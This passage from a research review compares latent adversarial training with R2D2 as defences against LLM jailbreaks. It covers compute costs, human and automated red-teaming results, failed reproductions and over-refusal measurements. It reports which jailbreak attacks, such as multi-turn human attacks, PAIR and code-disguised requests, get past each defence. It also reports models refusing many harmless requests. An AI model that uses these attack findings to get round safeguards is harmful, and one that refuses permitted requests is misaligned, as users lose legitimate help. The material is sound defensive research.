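Here $T$ is the number of weight updates, and each update uses $u$ harmless examples and $h$ harmful ones. The first term covers the update itself, in which each harmful example counts twice because it has a "toward" and an "away" loss. The other two terms cover the attack, which runs for $k$ rounds. Each round of GCG takes one backward pass and $B+1$ forward passes, where $B$ is the number of candidate substitutions.

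For R2D2 they used $T = 2{,}000$, $u = 224$, $h = 32$, $k = 5$ and $B = 512$:

$$N = 2{,}000 \times (576 + 82{,}080 + 160) = 165{,}632{,}000$$

The middle term, the testing of candidates, makes up 99% of the total. Embedding-space training has no candidates to test, so $B = 0$. With ten attack steps, eight harmful examples per update and 780 updates, its total is 234,000 passes. The ratio is 708, close to the 729 in the later comparison. (The ratio of 299 that Xhonneux and colleagues give for whole training runs compares R2D2 with a second variant of their method, which needs more passes.)

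### From passes to GPU-hours

Sheshadri and colleagues found that targeted latent adversarial training used about 36 times fewer GPU-hours (the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran) than R2D2. This is still a large reduction, but the ratio is a twentieth of the ratio in passes.

The pass count exaggerates R2D2's relative training time because it ignores parallelism. The 513 forward passes in a round of GCG don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process many of them in a batch, which usually takes much less time than running them one by one. The steps of a gradient attack on embeddings or activations have to run in sequence, because each starts from the result of the last. The count also gives forward and backward passes equal weight, although a backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic. This exaggerates R2D2's relative compute, because nearly all of its passes are forward,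 whereas half of those in embedding-space training are backward.

Parallelism may not explain the whole discrepancy. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one weight update on a single A100 at 1,568 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for their own method. If those updates contained 32 and 8 harmful examples, as in their formulas, R2D2 took about 122 times as long per harmful example. That is close to the ratio of 128 in passes per adversarial example, so batching hardly helped in this test.

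The assumed length of the run matters at least as much. Two thousand updates at 1,568 seconds each would take about 870 GPU-hours, nearly seven times the 128 that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the original R2D2 run. Using that run's 500 steps and eight strings per step in the formula cuts R2D2's total to about a sixteenth and its ratio to embedding-space training from 708 to about 45. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the assumed settings, and this calculation doesn't establish which ones Sheshadri and colleagues used for their own R2D2 run.

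GPU-hours are the better guide to what a developer would pay, but they are imperfect. Sheshadri and colleagues ran R2D2 on eight GPUs and everything else on one, and used both A100s and the faster H100s. Every run finished in under 12 hours, so R2D2 took less than 96 GPU-hours. RT-EAT-LAT took a thirty-sixth as many GPU-hours as R2D2, or less than about three. Because R2D2 ran on eight GPUs at once, it took only about four and a half times as long as RT-EAT-LAT to finish.

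The factor of 36 in GPU-hours is about one and a half orders of magnitude, so the phrase "orders of magnitude less compute" in the paper's abstract fits the pass count better. In the abstract of another version, which has a different first author, Ewart and colleagues wrote "at a fraction of the cost", which is true on either measure.

### Costs in dollars

*MIXAT* (2025), which introduces a training method that combines reworded requests with embedding perturbations, gives separate estimates of the compute these methods use on Zephyr-7B. The R2D2 row uses the time that Mazeika and colleagues reported, and the other two rows come from new training runs. The GPU-hours column is the product of the two columns before it.

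| Method | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | 128 | $192.00 |
| Embedding-space training | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | 13.3 | $20.00 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 1.7 | $8.30 |

Training with LAT was about 23 times cheaper than training with R2D2. It took 77 times fewer GPU-hours, but this overstates the difference in compute because LAT ran on an H200, a newer and much faster chip than the A100s used for R2D2. *MIXAT* reports that training its own method on Zephyr-7B took 8 GPU-hours on A100s and a little over 2 on an H200. By this rough conversion, the LAT run would have needed between 6 and 7 A100-hours, about a twentieth of R2D2's 128.

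R2D2 and embedding-space training both ran on A100s, so their GPU-hours are directly comparable. These differ by a factor of less than ten, whereas the two methods' pass counts differ by a factor of 708. The compute estimates in *MIXAT* also differ between embedding-space training and LAT, which have the same pass count in the 2024 comparison. LAT's estimate is lower largely because it trained for 100 steps, compared with 760 for embedding-space training.

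All of these figures are for a single training run, but LAT needs some trial and error first. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of perturbation bounds in every experiment, and reported that the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size affected the results. R2D2 has no perturbation bound to tune, so this search adds compute only for LAT. By their figures, one R2D2 run uses 36 times as many GPU-hours as one RT-EAT-LAT run, so ten trial runs of RT-EAT-LAT would still use less than a third as many as one R2D2 run.

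## Independent tests and attempts to reproduce the result

Sheshadri and colleagues released the Llama-3-8B model they trained with the full method. Other groups have since attacked it, tried to reproduce it and used LAT as a baseline for their own methods. Their results address whether the model resists attacks its developers didn't try, whether the public code produces an equally robust model, and whether LAT still compares well with R2D2. The evidence on R2D2 comes from Zephyr-7B, and none of the Llama-3 results below include R2D2.

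### Human attackers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) tested several defences built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team, mostly from Scale AI, used 240 requests from HarmBench to compare six automated attacks with experienced human red-teamers, people who probe models for failures. Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request and could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked, but had no access to its weights. If the first red-teamer only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch.

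The table gives ASRs in per cent for the three open defences. Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, disrupt the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

| Attack | Circuit breakers | Targeted LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 |
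| Human red-teamers | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 |

The automated results support the original paper. Even when an attacker could try all six automated methods, they succeeded against the LAT model on only 24 of the 240 requests, whereas human attackers succeeded on 181. Circuit breakers and LAT performed almost equally well against the automated attacks but were 24 points apart against human attackers.

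Li and colleagues caution against comparing the human and automated figures directly. The automated attacks had a single turn, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one. Nobody tested people who were limited to one message, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of human skill. Some of the automated attacks, however, had access to the model's weights. The people also had a time limit, while the programs ran for a set number of steps. Comparisons between defences also need care, because the group of red-teamers changed from one defence to the next and some were probably more skilled than others.

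If anything, the grading understated the human attackers' success. GPT-4o made the final check on jailbreaks that human reviewers had already accepted, and it rejected about 11% of those against the LAT model. Real attackers may also spend far longer than 30 minutes on the one request they care about.

More seriously, the study has no human red-teaming results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a defence, so it doesn't show how much LAT helped against human attackers. One red-teamer found the LAT model only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama-3, while others said it was harder to break than most models they had worked on. Successful attacks on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, the longest of the four defences in the study.

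### Automated attacks in later studies

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, tested both kinds of LAT on Llama-3-8B. Their own method, LATPC, trains the model while removing the parts of its activations most closely tied to refusal, then corrects for over-refusal when the model is in use. They used harmful requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The "adaptive attack" in the table combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens.

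| Attack and dataset | Original model | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT | LATPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, HarmBench | 62.4 | 39.0 | 11.3 | 17.0 |
| PAIR, AdvBench | 78.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| PAIR, JailbreakBench | 51.0 | 30.0 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| Adaptive, HarmBench | 91.8 | 85.5 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Adaptive, AdvBench | 76.0 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 63.0 |
| Adaptive, JailbreakBench | 93.0 | 75.0 | 30.0 | 27.0 |

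Yi and colleagues label the untargeted method "LAT", so its much weaker results are easy to mistake for those of targeted LAT. The gap between the two methods is independent support for giving the adversary a target. Targeted LAT also performed about as well as the newer method, LATPC. Both had an average attack success rate of 7.5% on JailbreakBench over six test conditions, and on AdvBench LATPC's rate was slightly lower, at 15.5% compared with 16.8%.

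The adaptive attack's success depended as much on the requests as on the defence. It beat targeted LAT on 12.9% of HarmBench requests and 67% of AdvBench requests. The higher AdvBench rate is surprising because Sheshadri and colleagues had used AdvBench examples to generate their training requests.

Targeted LAT trained only in English is weak against jailbreaks in other languages, at least on Llama-2. *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) extended targeted LAT to a range of languages, including ones with little training text, and applied it to Llama-2-7B-chat. This version cut the average success rate of multilingual jailbreaks by 75% compared with the original model and by 71% compared with English-only targeted LAT. These figures imply that English-only training had cut the rate by only about 14%, because if the original rate is 100, the multilingual version's rate is 25, which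 is 71% below about 86.

Chen and colleagues, who argue that a fixed harmful target makes the training attacks too narrow, got more favourable results for targeted LAT in multilingual tests. They scored the harmfulness of responses instead of counting successful attacks. Targeted LAT lowered the multilingual score on Llama-3 from 10.0 to 4.2, with similar proportional drops on Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so their results don't directly conflict, but it remains unclear how well English training carries over to other languages.

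Their evidence that targeted LAT is narrow is strongest on requests disguised as code. On Llama-3, targeted LAT lowered the CodeChameleon score only from 22.3 to 19.2, whereas their target-free method lowered it to 8.3. This attack accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the two methods over seven attacks on that model. On the other six, targeted LAT averaged 4.5 and the target-free method 3.5, and targeted LAT did slightly better on one of them. The gap was wider and more evenly spread across attacks on Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The criticism therefore seems right about some unusual formats, but on Llama-3 a fixed target was nearly as good against the other attacks.

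### Retraining with the public code

*MIXAT* tested the released Llama-3 model and a second model trained for the paper with the published code. Each of 40 HarmBench requests was tried unaltered and with six attacks, and it counted as broken if any of the seven attempts got a harmful answer. The attacks included PAP, which rewords requests using persuasion techniques, and a set of human-written jailbreaks. The first six rows below are ASRs, and the last three are scores where higher is better. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that an over-cautious model might refuse, and ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

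| | Original Llama-3-8B | Released LAT model | Retrained LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 67.5 | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| PAP | 45.0 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.5 | 25.0 | 52.5 |
| GCG | 47.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| AutoDAN | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Any attack | 90.0 | 40.0 | 67.5 |
| XSTest compliance | 98.0 | 63.6 | 84.4 |
| MT-Bench | 73.3 | 67.3 | 72.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 79.1 | 73.1 | 57.9 |

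They say they could not reproduce the released model's robustness. The any-attack scores differ by 11 requests out of 40, and part of that difference could be chance. The team ran their attacks three times against one model trained with embedding perturbations and got any-attack scores of 70%, 40% and 55%. They say randomness in the attacks most affects models with middling scores like these.

Luck in the attacks can't explain the bottom rows, though, because XSTest and ARC-Easy involve no attacks and the team ran them without random sampling. The retrained model complied with many more harmless requests than the released one and was better at conversation. A weaker version of the same training might produce both changes. But the retrained model also lost 21 points on ARC-Easy, compared with 6 for the released model. The public code seems to have produced a different model rather than a slightly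 less robust copy.

Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that LAT is sensitive to its settings, so another group's failed first attempt to reproduce the result is not very surprising. The same group found the released model fairly robust, so the failure doesn't undermine that model's results. But it does weaken the case that a developer can get the published performance just by running the code.

*MIXAT* also proposes its own method, which may have been tuned more carefully than its rivals. On Llama-3, the ASR when counting a success by any attack was 25.0% for this method and 40.0% for the released LAT model, but the *MIXAT* model complied with only 40.0% of XSTest prompts. *MIXAT* does report some results that favour LAT. Against a strengthened few-shot jailbreak, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, the released LAT model had an ASR of 0%, compared with 8% for the *MIXAT*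 model and 94% for the original Llama-3.

The released model's any-attack score of 40% is four times the 10% that Li and colleagues found with six automated attacks, probably mainly because their six included neither PAP nor the human-written jailbreaks. PAIR also did better in the *MIXAT* test, succeeding 20% of the time compared with 5.8%. Adding attacks can raise an any-attack score but not lower it, so these scores are comparable only between tests that use the same attacks.

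### Over-refusal on borderline requests

In the original tests, Llama-3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests after training with the full method, but later groups found much more over-refusal. The released model refused or otherwise failed to comply with 36.4% of requests in XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 2.0% for the original Llama-3. On OR-Bench, a similar collection, Yi and colleagues found that targeted LAT raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 10.0% to 44.6%, and Chen and colleagues measured a rise from 10.0% to 38.4%.

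The difference probably comes from the requests. *MIXAT* also reports that the released model answered all 40 simple harmless questions phrased like HarmBench requests. The model seems to answer plainly innocent requests, even when they are worded like harmful ones, but it often refuses requests that touch on a dangerous subject. The phrase search used in the original tests would also miss evasive answers, which Yi and colleagues counted as refusals.

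The increase in refusals varies with the starting model. Chen and colleagues measured a rise from 5.6% to 21.5% on Qwen2.5 and from 1.2% to 4.7% on Mistral, so a developer can't assume that the Llama-3 figure applies elsewhere. A different training method can also reduce the increase. Llama-3 trained with their target-free method refused 19.5% of OR-Bench prompts, about half as many as with targeted LAT, and had lower harmfulness scores on six of the seven attacks.

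### LAT and R2D2 on Zephyr-7B

The *MIXAT* tests include R2D2 and two versions of LAT on Zephyr-7B, one with the KL penalty and one with ordinary fine-tuning. For R2D2, the *MIXAT* team used the model that Mazeika and colleagues released. No LAT version of Zephyr was publicly available, so the team trained both LAT versions themselves.

| | Original Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | LAT, KL penalty | LAT, fine-tuning |
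|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 85.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 85.0 | 27.5 |
| GCG | 85.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| Any attack | 100.0 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| XSTest compliance | 98.8 | 33.6 | 93.2 | 38.4 |
| MMLU | 56.2 | 56.1 | 55.4 | 22.9 |
| MT-Bench | 61.4 | 50.2 | 62.1 | 54.4 |

LAT with fine-tuning has the best result in the any-attack row, R2D2 is second, and LAT with the KL penalty is almost useless by that measure. But the fine-tuned LAT model scored 22.9 on MMLU, which is no better than guessing because each question has four options. Few developers would want to use a model with that score, whatever the cause. The model could still hold a conversation, as its MT-Bench score was higher than R2D2's, and it may have lost the ability to answer in the test's format more than the knowledge itself.

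R2D2 and LAT with the KL penalty are harder to rank, because some of R2D2's robustness may come from refusing more often. Suppose the KL model had a filter that refused a random 64% of all requests, harmful or not, however the user worded them. The model's XSTest compliance would fall from 93.2% to R2D2's 33.6%, and its any-attack score would fall in the same proportion, from 97.5% to about 35%. That is less than half of R2D2's 77.5%. The calculation shows that the order of two models can reverse once they refuse harmless requests equally often, but it doesn't prove that LAT is better.

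*MIXAT* also trained Zephyr to refuse persuasively reworded requests, without using perturbations. In the same tests, this model had the same any-attack score as R2D2, 77.5%, but it complied with 94.0% of XSTest prompts.

R2D2's low PAIR score also depends on the requests. When 40 harmful requests from XSTest replaced those from HarmBench, PAIR's success rate against the same R2D2 model rose from 7.5% to 87.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that R2D2 responded partly to the grammar of HarmBench-style requests, which would explain such a rise. R2D2's MMLU score also fell from 56.1% in the usual test, which has no conversation formatting, to 47.8% with that formatting, while the original Zephyr lost less than a point.

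LAT's clear lead over R2D2 in the original paper did not carry over to Zephyr, a model without safety training. This doesn't overturn the Llama-2 comparison, because Llama-2-7B-chat already refused most harmful requests, whereas LAT had to create nearly all of Zephyr's refusals. The Zephyr LAT models also came from the team that couldn't reproduce the released Llama-3 model. That team reported the same difficulty on Zephyr, where each gain in robustness greatly reduced compliance and accuracy.

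A fairer comparison would adjust each defence until the models complied with the same share of harmless requests, then compare their ASRs. Training usually fixes the balance between robustness and compliance, but it can be adjusted afterwards. *MIXAT* scaled the weight changes from training up and down for two other methods, and found that larger changes gave lower ASRs and eventually more over-refusal. Doing the same for LAT and R2D2 would show each defence's ASR at a range of compliance rates instead of just one.

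*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares LAT with an adjustable defence. A sparse autoencoder translates a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The defence shifts the features that jailbreaks tend to change, and the developer chooses how many to shift and how far. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adjustable defence was about as safe as LAT and preserved markedly more usefulness, measured as an average of MMLU, instruction-following and fluency. On two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B, LAT reached a higher level of safety than the adjustable defence could. LAT had about twice as much training data, so the paper treats it as a reference point rather than a direct comparison.

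The Zephyr comparison doesn't hold compute equal either, since R2D2's training run used far more GPU time than LAT's. LAT's compute needs may fall further. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that an eight-step search for perturbations takes about two thirds of LAT's computation. They ran the search on a trimmed copy of the model and trained only a tiny set of added parameters, which cut the computation per training step by an average of 29.6% but also reduced robustness somewhat. They tested text classifiers, so the saving could be different for chat models.
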